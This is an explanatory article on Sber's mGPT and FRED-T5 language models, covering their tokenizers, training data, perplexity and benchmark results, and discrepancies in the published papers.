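# Sber's mGPT and FRED-T5 language models

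## Sber's language models before 2022 and the ideas behind them

mGPT and FRED-T5 are language models from researchers at Sber, Russia's largest bank, who put them online for anyone to download. mGPT, published in April 2022, continues text in 61 languages, in the manner of OpenAI's GPT-3. FRED-T5, from 2023, is a pair of Russian models that read one text and write another, which suits them to jobs like summarising.

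### Tokens, training and testing

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into units called tokens. Common words usually stay whole, while rarer ones are split into pieces. A byte-level tokenizer, such as mGPT's, can split a very unfamiliar string into single bytes. The vocabulary is the list of all possible tokens, and developers choose how large to make it. Sber's Russian T5 models have vocabularies of 32,000 tokens, and its Russian BERT models have 120,000.

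Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage of training. The training program hides parts of a large amount of ordinary, unlabeled text, the model predicts the hidden parts, and the program adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside the network, hundreds of millions of them or more) to make the next prediction slightly better. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on labeled examples of one task, such as pairs of sentences marked to show whether the second follows from the first. Such examples cost money to collect, and for many languages nobody has collected them.

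GPT-3 popularized a way around this that requires no further training. In zero-shot testing, the tester writes the question as text and the model continues it. In few-shot testing, the tester puts a few solved examples before the question. Multiple-choice tasks can be scored without the model writing an answer. The tester writes one sentence per option ("The cat is asleep because it is tired", "The cat is asleep because it is made of tin"), has the model compute the probability of each, and counts the most probable one as the model's choice.

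Testing a model by prompt takes little work, but the wording matters a great deal. In *Few-shot Learning with Multilingual Generative Language Models*, Lin, Mihaylov and colleagues (2021) tried several wordings on the largest version of XGLM, the multilingual GPT-style model that Meta published in December 2021. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing gets about 33% right. With an English question frame around the sentences, XGLM averaged 45.2% zero-shot across English, Chinese, Spanish and Hindi. With a Chinese frame written by a native speaker, the same model averaged 34.4% on the same questions. A poor score from any model tested this way may therefore be due to the prompt.

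A model has open weights when its makers publish its trained parameters, so that others can run it on their own machines, fine-tune it or examine its internals. OpenAI offered GPT-3 only as an online service, but Sber's group released the weights of its Russian models. *A Family of Pretrained Transformer Language Models for Russian* (Zmitrovich, Abramov and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual reasons for doing so, which are that open weights speed up research and let companies build products without starting from nothing.

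### Encoders, decoders and both together

Take the sentence «Кошка спит на диване» ("The cat is sleeping on the sofa"), and pretend that each word is one token.

An encoder processes the whole sentence at once. In pretraining, it is trained to predict missing words from the words on both sides, such as «спит» ("is sleeping") in «Кошка ___ на диване» ("The cat ___ on the sofa"). It outputs a list of numbers for each token, representing that token in context. Fine-tuning then teaches the model to turn those numbers into a label, such as "polite" or "rude". Encoders are good at this kind of classification but poorly suited to writing text.

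A decoder-only model predicts each word using only the words before it. After «Кошка» it predicts «спит», after «Кошка спит» it predicts «на» ("on"), and after «Кошка спит на» it predicts «диване» ("the sofa"). Its prediction of the verb can't draw on the word for sofa, which comes later. In exchange for this limit, the model can generate text for as long as you like by adding each prediction to the text and predicting again. Any task that can be phrased as a text to continue can be tested with a prompt. GPT-3, XGLM and mGPT are all decoder-only models.

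An encoder-decoder model has two networks. The encoder processes the whole of a text with a gap, such as «Кошка ___ диване», and the decoder uses the encoder's output to generate the missing words, «спит на», one token at a time. After fine-tuning, the input can be a news article and the output its summary. FRED-T5 follows the approach of Google's T5 but mixes several kinds of gap-filling task.

### Perplexity

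For a language with no test sets, perplexity may be the only score there is, because it needs nothing but ordinary text that the model did not train on. It measures how badly the model predicted that text. For a text of N tokens:

`perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log p(x_i | x_<i) )`

Here p(x_i | x_<i) is the probability the model assigns to token i given all the tokens before it. The sum runs over the whole text, and the logarithm is natural.

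Suppose a model reads «Кошка спит на диване» and assigns the four tokens probabilities of 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −2.079, −1.386, −0.693 and −1.386, which sum to −5.545. Dividing the sum by 4 and changing the sign gives 1.386, and the exponential of 1.386 is 4. This perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens at each step. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1.

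Dividing by N, the number of tokens, makes it misleading to compare perplexities across tokenizers. Suppose another tokenizer cuts the same sentence into six pieces, Кош-ка, спит, на, диван-е, and a second model gives the whole sentence the same probability as the first, 1 in 256. The sum is still −5.545, but now we divide it by 6, and perplexity falls to 2.52. The second model is no better at Russian. Its perplexity is lower because the same total probability is spread over more tokens, which are easier to predict on average.

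Dividing by the number of characters avoids this problem. The sentence has 20 characters, counting spaces, so both models score 1.32. However, the result is on a completely different scale, and it still can't be compared across languages. The English translation above has 31 characters, so a model that gave it the same probability of 1 in 256 would score 1.20 per character instead of 1.32.

Shliazhko, Fenogenova and colleagues used both versions in *mGPT*. They divided by characters when they compared five tokenizers on small trial models, because each tokenizer splits the same text into a different number of tokens. They divided by tokens when they scored the finished models in each language. Those scores are fine for comparing the smaller mGPT with the larger one, since the two share a tokenizer and read the same test texts, but I would not use them to compare languages.

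A shared tokenizer usually splits text into the smallest pieces in the languages it has seen least. Small pieces are easier to predict, so a low perplexity for Tuvan doesn't necessarily mean that the model is good at Tuvan.

### The Russian models

By the time of mGPT the group had already worked through all three designs in Russian. Zmitrovich and colleagues later described the whole family in one place. These are the members that matter most for what followed:

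| Model | Type | Parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ruBERT | encoder | 178 million; 427 million | 30 GB: Russian Wikipedia, news |
| ruRoBERTa | encoder | 355 million | 250 GB: Russian Wikipedia, news, books |
| ruGPT-3 | decoder-only | 125 million; 355 million; 760 million | 450 GB: Russian and English Wikipedia, news, books, web pages |
| ruT5 | encoder-decoder | 222 million; 737 million | 300 GB: Russian Wikipedia, news, books, web pages |

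DeepPavlov, another Russian developer, had a Russian BERT before Sber did. Zmitrovich and colleagues say Sber's ruBERT adds a larger version and was trained with more computing power on similar text. The computing used for Sber's models then grew quickly. The smaller ruBERT took 8 days to train on 16 graphics processors, while the largest ruGPT-3 listed took 16 days on 128, sixteen times as much computing.

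The family paper leaves out a larger ruGPT-3 model, called XL. The project's own notes, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Russian GPT-3 models*, put its perplexity on test text at 12.05, against 13.6 for the 760-million-parameter model and 17.4 for the 355-million one. The larger models did better, as expected, provided that all three were tested on the same text. The larger mGPT has a perplexity between 2 and 10 on Russian, but this may not reflect a large improvement, since both the tokenizer and the test text were different.

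The two accounts of ruGPT-3 also differ on how much text it was trained on. Zmitrovich and colleagues give 80 billion tokens as the total over all of pretraining. According to the project notes, the dataset itself was 80 billion tokens, and the models were trained on it for three or four passes. The figures in the notes seem more likely. A Cyrillic letter takes up two bytes, so 450 GB is more than 225 billion characters, or about three per token if a single pass is 80 billion tokens. If 80 billion were the total over four passes, each token would average at least eleven characters, which is far too long for Russian.

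On Russian SuperGLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tests including a broad diagnostic, the larger ruT5 averaged 68.3 out of 100, ruRoBERTa 68.1 and the 760-million-parameter ruGPT-3 50.5. People score 81.1. Zmitrovich and colleagues fine-tuned ruT5 and ruRoBERTa on the tasks but tested ruGPT-3 zero-shot, so the results don't establish that the GPT design is worse. Some of the 18-point gap must come from this difference in testing, but the table of results doesn't show how much.

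The comparison with multilingual models is cleaner because both sides were fine-tuned, and the Russian-only models scored higher. Google's mT5-large, which covers about a hundred languages, averaged 56.0, while ruT5-large averaged 68.3. XLM-R-large, a multilingual encoder, scored 63.9, while ruRoBERTa scored 68.1.

### Why build a multilingual GPT?

Russian has hundreds of gigabytes of text to train on, but a model trained only on Tuvan, Kalmyk or Buryat would have very little. Researchers train multilingual models in the hope that what a model learns from larger languages will help it with smaller ones.

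The multilingual models that covered the most languages, such as mT5 and XLM-R, generally relied on fine-tuning, which requires labelled examples that small languages lack. GPT-3 could do without those examples, but only 7% of its training text was in languages other than English. Lin and colleagues came closest to solving both problems with XGLM, a set of four decoder-only models with 564 million to 7.5 billion parameters, trained on up to 500 billion tokens in 30 languages from 16 language families. The raw data contained six times as much English as the next most common language, so they repeated text from the less common languages to reduce the imbalance.

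In zero-shot tests of multilingual commonsense reasoning, the largest XGLM beat a GPT-3 model of similar size by 7.4 percentage points. On eight English tasks, it fell 10.9% behind the same GPT-3 model on average. The languages in a multilingual model share its limited capacity, so adding more leaves less for each.

XGLM's 30 languages left out most of those spoken in and around Russia. Shliazhko and colleagues wanted a GPT-style model that included them, and describe theirs as the first attempt to do so. Its 61 languages include official languages of former Soviet republics, such as Kazakh, Tajik and Armenian, and languages of peoples within Russia, such as Bashkir, Chuvash, Yakut and Tuvan. The plan was risky because it doubled XGLM's number of languages with one model of only 1.3 billion parameters and another of 13 billion, and because few people would be able to check the results in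 many of the added languages.

### One group, several names

Anyone who looks these models up will find at least five names. Sberbank, a bank majority-owned by the Russian state, dropped "bank" from its branding in September 2020 and became Sber (Cordell, 2020, *Russia's Sberbank Unveils Sweeping Transformation Into Tech Company*).

SberDevices is the technology company in the Sber group that works on speech, AI and smart devices, according to the Connectivity Standards Alliance's *Sberbank* page. At the same 2020 event, it launched a family of voice assistants under the brand Salute, according to ICT.Moscow's *Sberbank presented new services in the ecosystem* (2020). The name SaluteDevices presumably comes from that brand. Both the mGPT paper and the paper about the Russian family list SaluteDevices as the employer. In April 2023, www1.ru (2023) wrote "SalutDevices (SberDevices)", as if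 the two names referred to one company. The older name was still in use in 2024, when a www1.ru report on office equipment, *Интерактивные панели, экраны и комплекты для видеосвязи* (2024), named SberDevices as the developer and called it a partner of Sber.

Alena Fenogenova, Maria Tikhonova, Vladislav Mikhailov and Tatiana Shavrina co-wrote both papers, and Shavrina also contributed to the ruGPT-3 code.

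The last two names, sberbank-ai and ai-forever, are accounts on Hugging Face, the website where most open-weight models are hosted. In the edit history of ai-forever's *FRED-T5-1.7B* (2023), changes from 20 to 24 January 2023 appear under sberbank-ai, and changes from 9 April onwards under ai-forever. The first entry, from 20 January, also has the newer name, probably because the site filled it in later. On GitHub, where the code is hosted, AI Forever describes itself as a non-profit organisation with members from around the world and gives its location as Armenia. Its pages still show a tie to Sber. The mGPT model card is under ai-forever but credits the SberDevices team with training the model, and the code page links to the SberDevices blog, as the record at Ecosyste.ms shows. The group has not explained the change of name in either place.

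## mGPT, 2022: design, training and results

### Release

mGPT came out in pieces. Shliazhko and colleagues opened a page for it on Hugging Face on 7 April 2022, uploaded the weights of the 1.3-billion-parameter model (mGPT 1.3B from here on) on 18 April and replaced the file two days later. Their paper appeared on 15 April and the code repository on 21 April. They didn't release the 13-billion-parameter model, mGPT 13B, at first. In the journal version of the paper, from January 2024, Shliazhko and colleagues mention in a footnote that it is "also now released", without a date. On their code page, Shliazhko and colleagues link to it under the account name sberbank-ai, which had given way to ai-forever by April 2023, so it probably went online within a year or so of the smaller model.

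The journal version and the code page give the licence as MIT, while the Hugging Face page for mGPT 1.3B lists Apache 2.0. Both licences let anyone use, change and sell the model, so the mismatch matters little in practice.

### Training text

The training text consists of Wikipedia as it stood on 1 November 2020 and the multilingual version of C4, Google's cleaned-up collection of web pages. After cleaning, 46 billion characters of Wikipedia and 442 billion of C4 remained, about 600 GB in all.

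Shliazhko and colleagues first removed duplicates by computing a 64-bit hash of each document and keeping one document per hash. This removes only exact copies, because any change to the text almost certainly changes the hash. Next they compressed each document with zlib and kept those that shrank by a factor of between 1.2 and 8. Text that barely compresses tends to be junk such as stray code, and text that shrinks more than eightfold is mostly repetition. They then trained a small classifier to tell Wikipedia articles from the filtered web pages and used it to judge each document's quality by its resemblance to Wikipedia. Finally, they applied clean-up rules that work the same way in every language, because they lacked the linguistic expertise to write rules for particular ones.

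The training corpus was very uneven across languages. In a table from the 2022 version of the paper, Shliazhko and colleagues count 41 billion characters of English and 39 billion of Russian, but only about 20 million each of Tuvan, Kalmyk, Buryat, Chuvash and Yakut, roughly two thousand times less. For ten languages, including Tatar and Bashkir, the corpus contains practically no web text, only Wikipedia.

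The same table conflicts with the published list of languages. The team counted 60 languages in 2022 and 61 in the journal version. The journal's list includes Estonian, Javanese and Tagalog but omits Chinese and Dutch, although the team tested mGPT on both. The 2022 table has rows for Chinese and Dutch but not for the other three. Its rows add up exactly to the totals, 46.70 and 442.67 billion characters, and the journal version gives the same totals. So mGPT almost certainly trained on Chinese and Dutch, and probably on little or no Estonian, Javanese or Tagalog. This fits the models' scores on two-option commonsense questions. In Estonian, mGPT 1.3B got 52.0% right and mGPT 13B got 49.8%, no better than guessing, while in Indonesian they got 59.2% and 63.4%.

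### The tokenizer test

Before the main training, the team compared five ways of splitting text into tokens. They trained a 163-million-parameter model with each method on Wikipedia text in 40 languages, then measured perplexity per character on 10.7 MB of other Wikipedia text.

| Tokenizer | How it treats text | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Default | ordinary byte-level pieces | 6.94 |
| Case | replaces each capital with a marker and a small letter | 8.13 |
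| Arithmetic | as Case, but also splits numbers into digits | 7.99 |
| Combined | as Arithmetic, but also separates punctuation and spaces | 8.43 |
| Character | makes every character a token | 9.47 |

The default tokenizer clearly performed best, and the team used it for both mGPT models. The two versions of the paper differ on how long the small test models trained, which affects whether the comparison was fair. In 2022 Shliazhko and colleagues wrote that each model trained for two passes over the data, which would give all five the same text. In the journal version, each trained for 600,000 steps of fixed length. A fixed number of steps covers less text when tokens are short, so that design would favour the default. Splitting numbers into digits is also meant to help with arithmetic, which perplexity on Wikipedia barely measures. The team acknowledges that perplexity is only a partial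 measure.

### Architecture and training

OpenAI had described GPT-3's design but not released its code, so the team recreated the model from the code of its predecessor, GPT-2. They added Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed, two libraries for spreading training over many processors. mGPT 1.3B has 24 layers and represents each token by 2,048 numbers; mGPT 13B has 40 layers and uses 5,120. As in GPT-3, the layers alternate between dense attention, where each token can draw on all earlier tokens, and sparse attention, which saves computing by letting each token draw on only some of them.

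The smaller model trained for 14 days on 256 Nvidia V100 processors, and the larger one for 22 days on 512. Shliazhko and colleagues estimate the emissions at 15.9 and 47.5 tonnes of CO2, respectively.

The published totals for mGPT's training text don't match the team's other figures. Each training step used 2,048 sequences of 512 tokens, or about 1.05 million tokens, so the 600,000 steps come to 629 billion tokens. The journal version gives 400 billion, while the 2022 version and sberbank-ai's *Multilingual GPT model*, the model card for mGPT 1.3B, both give 440 billion. In the 2022 version, the team describes 400,000 steps followed by 200,000 more on a cleaner version of the data. The first 400,000 steps come to 419 billion tokens, so the most likely explanation is that the published totals leave out most or all of the second stage.

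The processor time is also odd, because mGPT 13B used only about three times as much as mGPT 1.3B, while a model with ten times as many parameters needs roughly ten times as much computing per token. Either the smaller model used its processors much less efficiently, which is quite possible, or the larger one trained on less text, which would help explain some of its poor results below.

The model card for *mGPT 13B* gives the wrong training settings. It lists 16 processors, a batch size of 4 and a context window of 2,048 tokens. These values come from the small tokenizer experiment and were apparently pasted in by mistake. Of these errors, the context window is the one that could mislead a user, because the model was trained on sequences of only 512 tokens.

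### Perplexity by language

In the 2022 version of the paper, mGPT 13B had an average perplexity of 8.44 across 60 languages on text held back from training, compared with 9.92 for mGPT 1.3B. The larger model did better in every language except Kazakh and Yoruba.

mGPT 13B scored 1.23 on Tatar, 1.92 on Armenian and 16.40 on English, but the languages with the lowest scores are not the ones it handles best. Shliazhko and colleagues printed samples in which both models continue Jorge Luis Borges's mock classification of animals. The larger model's sample labelled Tatar contains the letters қ and ғ, which Kazakh uses and Tatar does not. That is a single sample, but in the tagging test described below, the same model barely beat random guessing in both Tatar and Armenian.

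The team also found that languages in non-Latin scripts had lower perplexity, and the difference is statistically significant for both models. Smaller tokens may explain much of this difference.

Shliazhko and colleagues found no significant correlation between the amount of training text in a language and perplexity (p = 0.137 for the smaller model and 0.307 for the larger, against the usual threshold of 0.05). In their discussion, they still write that performance depends on how much text a language has, and they cite the correlation as a reason to build new corpora. But the correlation they describe is positive, so more text went with *worse* perplexity. They attribute this to small Wikipedias covering a narrow range of topics, which makes their text easy to predict.

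This test may have a worse problem. It measures the amount of text by the number of documents, and the 2022 table lists zero C4 documents for English, German and Russian, but about 35 billion characters for each. If the team used those counts, we can't use the test to judge the effect of corpus size.

### Multiple-choice tests against XGLM

The team compared mGPT mainly with XGLM, on tasks in several languages. In XWINO, the model must identify which noun a pronoun refers to. In XCOPA, it picks the more likely of two causes or effects, and in PAWS-X, it decides whether two similar sentences mean the same thing. In XNLI, it decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The team scored each option by its probability. They took the prompts from the XGLM paper and translated them with Google Translate for languages other than English. The few-shot scores in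 the journal version are averages over five runs.

| Accuracy, % | Examples | XWINO | PAWS-X | XCOPA | XNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | 0 | 56.2 | 53.1 | 55.5 | 40.6 |
| XGLM 1.7B | 0 | 54.2 | 50.3 | 55.5 | 42.6 |
| mGPT 13B | 0 | 59.3 | 51.5 | 58.2 | 42.6 |
| XGLM 7.5B | 0 | 59.2 | 50.1 | 55.5 | 44.7 |
| mGPT 1.3B | 4 | 56.8 | 52.2 | 54.8 | 37.4 |
| XGLM 1.7B | 4 | 57.9 | 45.9 | 56.2 | 38.8 |
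| mGPT 13B | 4 | 61.8 | 51.6 | 58.3 | 41.4 |
| XGLM 7.5B | 4 | 64.2 | 45.3 | 61.4 | 40.1 |
| Guessing | | 50 | 50 | 50 | 33.3 |

mGPT 1.3B roughly matches XGLM 1.7B with fewer parameters and twice as many languages, which is a respectable result, though most of these scores are only a few points above guessing. (In their introduction the authors credit this result to the 13-billion model, which can't be right, since that model is far larger than XGLM 1.7B.)

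Shliazhko and colleagues also report that mGPT 13B beats XGLM 7.5B zero-shot on every task except XNLI, but the evidence for this is weaker than it seems. The lead on XWINO is only 0.1 points, and both models score close to chance on PAWS-X. The 2.7-point lead on XCOPA depends on an XGLM score that looks like a copying error. In the detailed results from 2022, XGLM 1.7B and XGLM 7.5B have identical zero-shot scores in all eleven languages, which two different models would almost never produce. On the remaining task, hate-speech detection, XGLM 7.5B is listed at 50.1% in the summary table, but its scores in the five individual languages average 53.1%, the same as mGPT 13B's score.

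With four examples in the prompt, XGLM 7.5B gains five points on XWINO, overtaking mGPT 13B, and also leads on XCOPA. mGPT 13B stays ahead on PAWS-X only because XGLM scores below chance. mGPT 13B also leads by 1.3 points on XNLI, but with sixteen examples it drops to 33.3%, which is chance level. The 2022 version had 40.6% for the same test.

Adding examples to the prompt often made mGPT worse. On XNLI, mGPT 1.3B fell from 40.6% with no examples to 36.1% with one. The mGPT paper suggests that the models fail to follow the guidance in the examples. The machine-translated prompts may also have contributed, since the prompt's language strongly affected XGLM in the test by Lin and colleagues.

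### Tagging words

In these tests the model labels each word of a sentence, either with its part of speech (noun, verb and so on) or with the kind of name it belongs to, such as a person or a place. The team tried every possible label after each word and kept the most probable before moving on to the next. With no examples, the models gave every word the same label, so the journal version includes only the results with four examples.

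| Model | Names (F1) | Parts of speech (accuracy, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.1 | 5.8 |
| mGPT 1.3B | 15.0 | 24.4 |
| mGPT 13B | 10.9 | 20.9 |
| Fine-tuned encoders | 78.2–79.7 | 74.7–79.8 |

F1 combines the share of names a model finds with the share of its answers that are correct, and a perfect score is 100. Both mGPT models score far below the fine-tuned ones, and the smaller mGPT beats the larger. The gap is widest in small languages. In Buryat, mGPT 1.3B tagged 28.4% of words correctly and mGPT 13B tagged 7.7%, compared with 5.7% for random labels. Shliazhko and colleagues think that smaller models may encode linguistic information better. They also found that the models tend to repeat whichever label is most frequent in the prompt. Because the test used only one prompt format, it is unclear whether the low Buryat scores come from a weak grasp of the grammar or from trouble with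 an unusual layout.

The 2022 scores for the same naming task are best ignored. That year, Shliazhko and colleagues reported F1 scores of 0.85 and 0.84 with four examples (85 and 84 on the scale used in the table above), and slightly higher ones with none. They warned that the zero-shot scores could be misleading because most words in the data aren't names. If the 2022 scoring gave credit for those words, a model could do very well by labelling every word "not a name". In that case, the much lower journal scores would come from a stricter count.

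### Facts and writing

To test factual knowledge in 23 languages, the team turned facts into sentences like "Dante was born in ___" and had the models choose among three answers. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time. mGPT 13B scored 70% in English, 63% in Spanish, 49% in Russian and 37% in Bengali. It did worse than XGLM 7.5B in almost every language and about as well as GPT-3 Curie, an OpenAI model about the same size as XGLM.

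The larger mGPT scored up to seven points higher than the smaller one in widely spoken Western languages, but seven points lower in Bengali. The Russian score is surprisingly low for a language with nearly as much training text as English. Grammar may be part of the reason, because a name inserted into a fixed Russian sentence will often be in the wrong case.

In 2022, Shliazhko and colleagues also tested whether mGPT could answer questions about a paragraph in its own words, and it mostly couldn't. mGPT 1.3B scored 8.45 out of 100 for overlap with the correct answer, and mGPT 13B scored 5.52. With three worked examples, the scores fell to 1.95 and 0.2. The journal version drops this test and describes tests of generation on practical tasks as future work. Instead, it measures how varied mGPT 1.3B's vocabulary was in 100 story-writing samples in five languages. English was less varied than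 French, German or Spanish. The journal version therefore has no real evidence on how well mGPT writes, since stories with a varied vocabulary may still not make sense.

### The single-language versions

The group published 23 separate versions of mGPT 1.3B, each trained further on text in a single language. Most are languages of the former Soviet Union. One of them, Mari, is not among mGPT's original languages. Kalmyk has about 200,000 speakers, according to the model card for *Kalmyk mGPT 1.3B*. Other researchers helped collect the text, which included the Eastern Armenian National Corpus, film subtitles and TED talks.

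The published perplexities don't establish Shliazhko and colleagues' claim that the extra training improved the models' predictions. They range from 1.7 for Armenian to 40.8 for Tuvan, and for 16 of the 22 languages with a 2022 score, they are higher than those of the original mGPT 1.3B. Tuvan went from 10.3 to 40.8 and Persian from 6.1 to 33.4, while Kalmyk improved from 27.7 to 14.0. The test texts were different, so the higher scores don't prove that the models got worse either. Running the original model on the new test texts would show whether the extra training helped.

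### Hate speech and misuse

Only one of the team's tests concerns harmful content. They put a sentence such as "The sentence is racist" or "The sentence is normal" in front of a tweet, with five hostile and five harmless adjectives to choose from, and checked which the model found most probable. Zero-shot, mGPT 1.3B got 50.0% right and mGPT 13B 53.1%, where guessing gets 50%. The best result was 59.0%, for the larger model in English. In Polish all four mGPT and XGLM models scored exactly 50.0%, which suggests that they gave every tweet the same answer. (The text of the 2022 version has Polish accuracy as near zero, in conflict with its own table.)

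Shliazhko and colleagues suggest that the cause may be strong bias in the training text, interference between languages during training, or a faulty test set. The prompt is at least as likely a cause, since they noticed that the results changed with its wording, most of all in Polish. The test measures how well a model recognises hate speech, and a model that fails it may or may not write much hate speech.

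In their ethics statement, the authors warn that mGPT can reproduce stereotypes about gender, race, religion and sexual orientation, and that people could misuse it for propaganda in every language it supports. They mention adversarial defences and detectors of machine-written text as remedies, and hope to work with others on misuse. They don't report how often mGPT produces insults or stereotypes when prompted, although their conclusion lists "social bias tasks" among the evaluations. The filters they describe in detail target junk, repetition and text unlike Wikipedia, so a well-written hateful page could have passed all of them.

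## FRED-T5, 2023: design, training and results

### Release

FRED-T5 stands for "Full-scale Russian Enhanced Denoisers T5". ai-forever opened a Hugging Face page for the larger model on 20 January 2023 but uploaded the weights only on 9 April. It opened the smaller model's page on 28 February and uploaded those weights on 9 April too, according to the edit history of ai-forever's *FRED-T5-large* (2023). Users had only short model cards until September, when Zmitrovich and colleagues described both models in their paper on the Russian family. The conference version appeared in May 2024 in the proceedings of LREC-COLING in Turin.

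FRED-T5-large, the smaller model, has 820 million parameters. The larger model has 1.74 billion and is called FRED-T5-XL in the paper but FRED-T5-1.7B on Hugging Face.

FRED-T5's licence is unclear in the same way as mGPT's. The Hugging Face pages for both FRED-T5 models list Apache 2.0, but SberDevices' *FredT5-large*, the documentation for a spelling corrector built on the smaller model, lists that model's licence as MIT. Of the two licences, only Apache 2.0 explicitly grants patent rights, so a company might want to ask which one applies.

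### Seven ways of hiding text

Google's T5 learned mainly by filling short gaps in text. Tay and Dehghani explained in *UL2 20B* (2022) that models trained this way do well after fine-tuning but struggle when given only a prompt, while GPT-style models tend to have the opposite problem. To address this, they and their colleagues proposed in *UL2* (2022) training one model on a mixture of tasks, which they call denoisers. Some hide a few short pieces of text, some hide the end, and some hide very long pieces or half of the text. The short gaps are meant to teach knowledge, and the long ones to teach the model to write at length from limited information.

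Three numbers define a denoiser: the average length of a gap (μ), the share of the text hidden (r) and the number of gaps (n). FRED-T5 has seven denoisers, each with its own prefix, a special token at the start of the input that identifies the task. For a text of 512 tokens, they work out roughly as follows:

| Prefix | Share hidden | Tokens hidden | Average gap | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM | 25% | 128, all at the end | 128 | 1 |
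| SC1 | 15% | 77 | 3 | 26 |
| SC2 | 15% | 77 | 8 | 10 |
| SC3 | 15% | 77 | 64 | 1 |
| SC4 | 50% | 256 | 3 | 85 |
| SC5 | 50% | 256 | 8 | 32 |
| SC6 | 50% | 256 | 64 | 4 |

With the LM prefix, the encoder processes the first 384 tokens and the decoder writes the last 128, much as a GPT-style model continues a prompt. With SC1, the encoder gets nearly the whole text, with a numbered marker in each gap, and the decoder writes out the missing pieces. Most of these pieces are short enough to guess from the words around them. SC6 is much harder, because half the text is missing and each piece is several sentences long.

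The last column is calculated (tokens hidden divided by average gap length) because the paper's numbers can't be right. Zmitrovich and colleagues give n = 1 for all seven denoisers, but a single gap of 3 tokens is 0.6% of a 512-token text, not 15%. One gap fits LM exactly and SC3 roughly, but none of the others. Google's *UL2* paper fixes n at 1 only for the denoiser that hides the end of the text, and lets it vary with the length of the text and the gaps for the rest. FRED-T5 almost certainly does the same. Its vocabulary has 107 special tokens. Subtracting the seven prefixes leaves 100, which is the number of gap markers in the original T5. A model that never saw more than one gap per text would need only one marker.

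The seven settings come from UL2, so the changes are smaller than the new name suggests. FRED-T5 has seven prefixes, while UL2 has three, one for each broad type of task. FRED-T5 also draws gap lengths from a uniform distribution, whereas UL2 mostly uses a bell curve around the average. This presumably means that in FRED-T5 a gap averaging 3 tokens is equally likely to have any length from 1 to 5. The team also replaced UL2's tokenizer with a byte-level one of about 50,000 tokens. They report no experiment that tests any of these changes separately.

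The prefixes still work after pretraining, so a user can choose the kind of gap-filling. Zmitrovich, Kalmykov and Kadulin, in *FRED-T5 1.7B (Full-scale Russian Enhanced Denoisers T5)*, the larger model's card, demonstrate this with a story about a man called Kutuzov, the name of the Russian field marshal who fought Napoleon. The smaller model's card, *FRED-T5 large 820M (Full-scale Russian Enhanced Denoisers T5)*, has the same prompts with different answers. In translation:

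| Prefix | Prompt | FRED-T5-XL | FRED-T5-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM | Kutuzov set about telling his story of how he ended up here. It began | with his being in the army, serving in the artillery. | , as usual, with his being a prisoner. |
| SC1 | Kutuzov set about telling his story ___. It began with his being in the army, serving in the artillery. | how he fought | how he lived |
| SC5 | (same as for SC1) | how he became a general | (nothing) |

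The larger model's answers are all grammatical and sensible but very short, even for the LM prompt, where the model could have continued for much longer. The sample code on the smaller model's card loads the larger model, so it needs to be changed before it can reproduce the smaller model's answers.

### Training

Each model has a 24-layer encoder and a 24-layer decoder. FRED-T5-large represents each token with 1,024 numbers, and FRED-T5-XL uses 1,536. Sber trained both on the same 300 GB of Russian text as ruT5, in batches of 2,048 texts.

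FRED-T5-large trained for 35 days on 160 Nvidia V100 processors and then for 5 days on 80 of the newer A100s. FRED-T5-XL trained for 45 days on 112 A100s. Zmitrovich and colleagues estimate the emissions at 55.7 tonnes of CO2 for the smaller model and 52.7 for the larger, the highest in the Russian family. Both figures exceed the 47.5 tonnes estimated for mGPT 13B only because the two papers calculate emissions differently. The estimates for the Russian family assume about 9.2 kg per V100 per day, and the mGPT 13B estimate about 4.2 kg. At the higher rate, mGPT 13B would have emitted more than 100 tonnes.

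According to both model cards, the models trained for the first half of the time on only 1% of the data, about 3 GB, and without any prefixes. The paper's account of the training omits this. The sample contains roughly half a billion tokens, enough for about 500 steps at this batch size. A run of several weeks has far more steps, so the models must have repeated it many times. Zmitrovich and colleagues give no reason for this. It may have been a deliberate warm-up or a mistake that they discovered halfway, but either way the models probably learned less than the processor time and the 300 GB would suggest.

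### Russian SuperGLUE

Russian SuperGLUE is a benchmark that Shavrina, Fenogenova and colleagues introduced in *RussianSuperGLUE* (2020). Four of its authors later worked on the FRED-T5 paper. Zmitrovich and colleagues report these averages over the nine tasks:

| Model | Score | How the model was adapted to the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| People | 81.1 | |
| FRED-T5-XL | 75.2 | fine-tuning on all tasks together, then on each |
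| YaLM, 3.3 billion parameters | 71.1 | P-tuning |
| FRED-T5-XL, encoder only | 69.4 | fine-tuning on each task |
| FRED-T5-large | 69.0 | fine-tuning on all tasks together, then on each |
| ruT5-large | 68.3 | fine-tuning on all tasks together, then on each |
| ruRoBERTa-large | 68.1 | fine-tuning on each task |
| ruGPT-3-large | 50.5 | none |

FRED-T5-XL was clearly the best model in the comparison, but it is hard to say why, because the models were trained differently (see the right-hand column). ruGPT-3 had no fine-tuning, and Yandex's YaLM had only P-tuning, which trains a short sequence of numbers to put in front of each input and leaves the model unchanged. Even ruRoBERTa-large lacked the joint training stage that the encoder-decoder models had.

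The fairest test of the new denoisers is to compare FRED-T5-large with ruT5-large, since the two are similar in size and had the same data and fine-tuning. FRED-T5-large scores only 0.7 points higher, and took more than four times as much processor time to train. This fits Google's results in *UL2*, where a small-scale experiment found that the mixture raised an encoder-decoder model's score on the English SuperGLUE from 72.0 to 73.1 after fine-tuning. The mixture helped much more when the model got a single example in its prompt, raising a summarization score from 7.5 to 11.5. Zmitrovich and colleagues tested FRED-T5 only after fine-tuning, when the mixture could be expected to help least. Most of FRED-T5-XL's lead over ruT5-large probably comes from its size and longer training.

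The table puts FRED-T5-XL 5.9 points behind people, which doesn't match the paper's text, where the gap is described as narrowed by up to 4.9 points. The 5.9-point gap depends partly on MuSeRC, a reading task in which a question can have several correct answers. People got an exact-match score of only 42.0 on it, while FRED-T5-XL got 76.2. Ambiguous questions or hasty annotators seem a likelier explanation than a model that reads so much better than people do. Without MuSeRC, people average 83.6 and FRED-T5-XL 74.1, a gap of 9.5 points.

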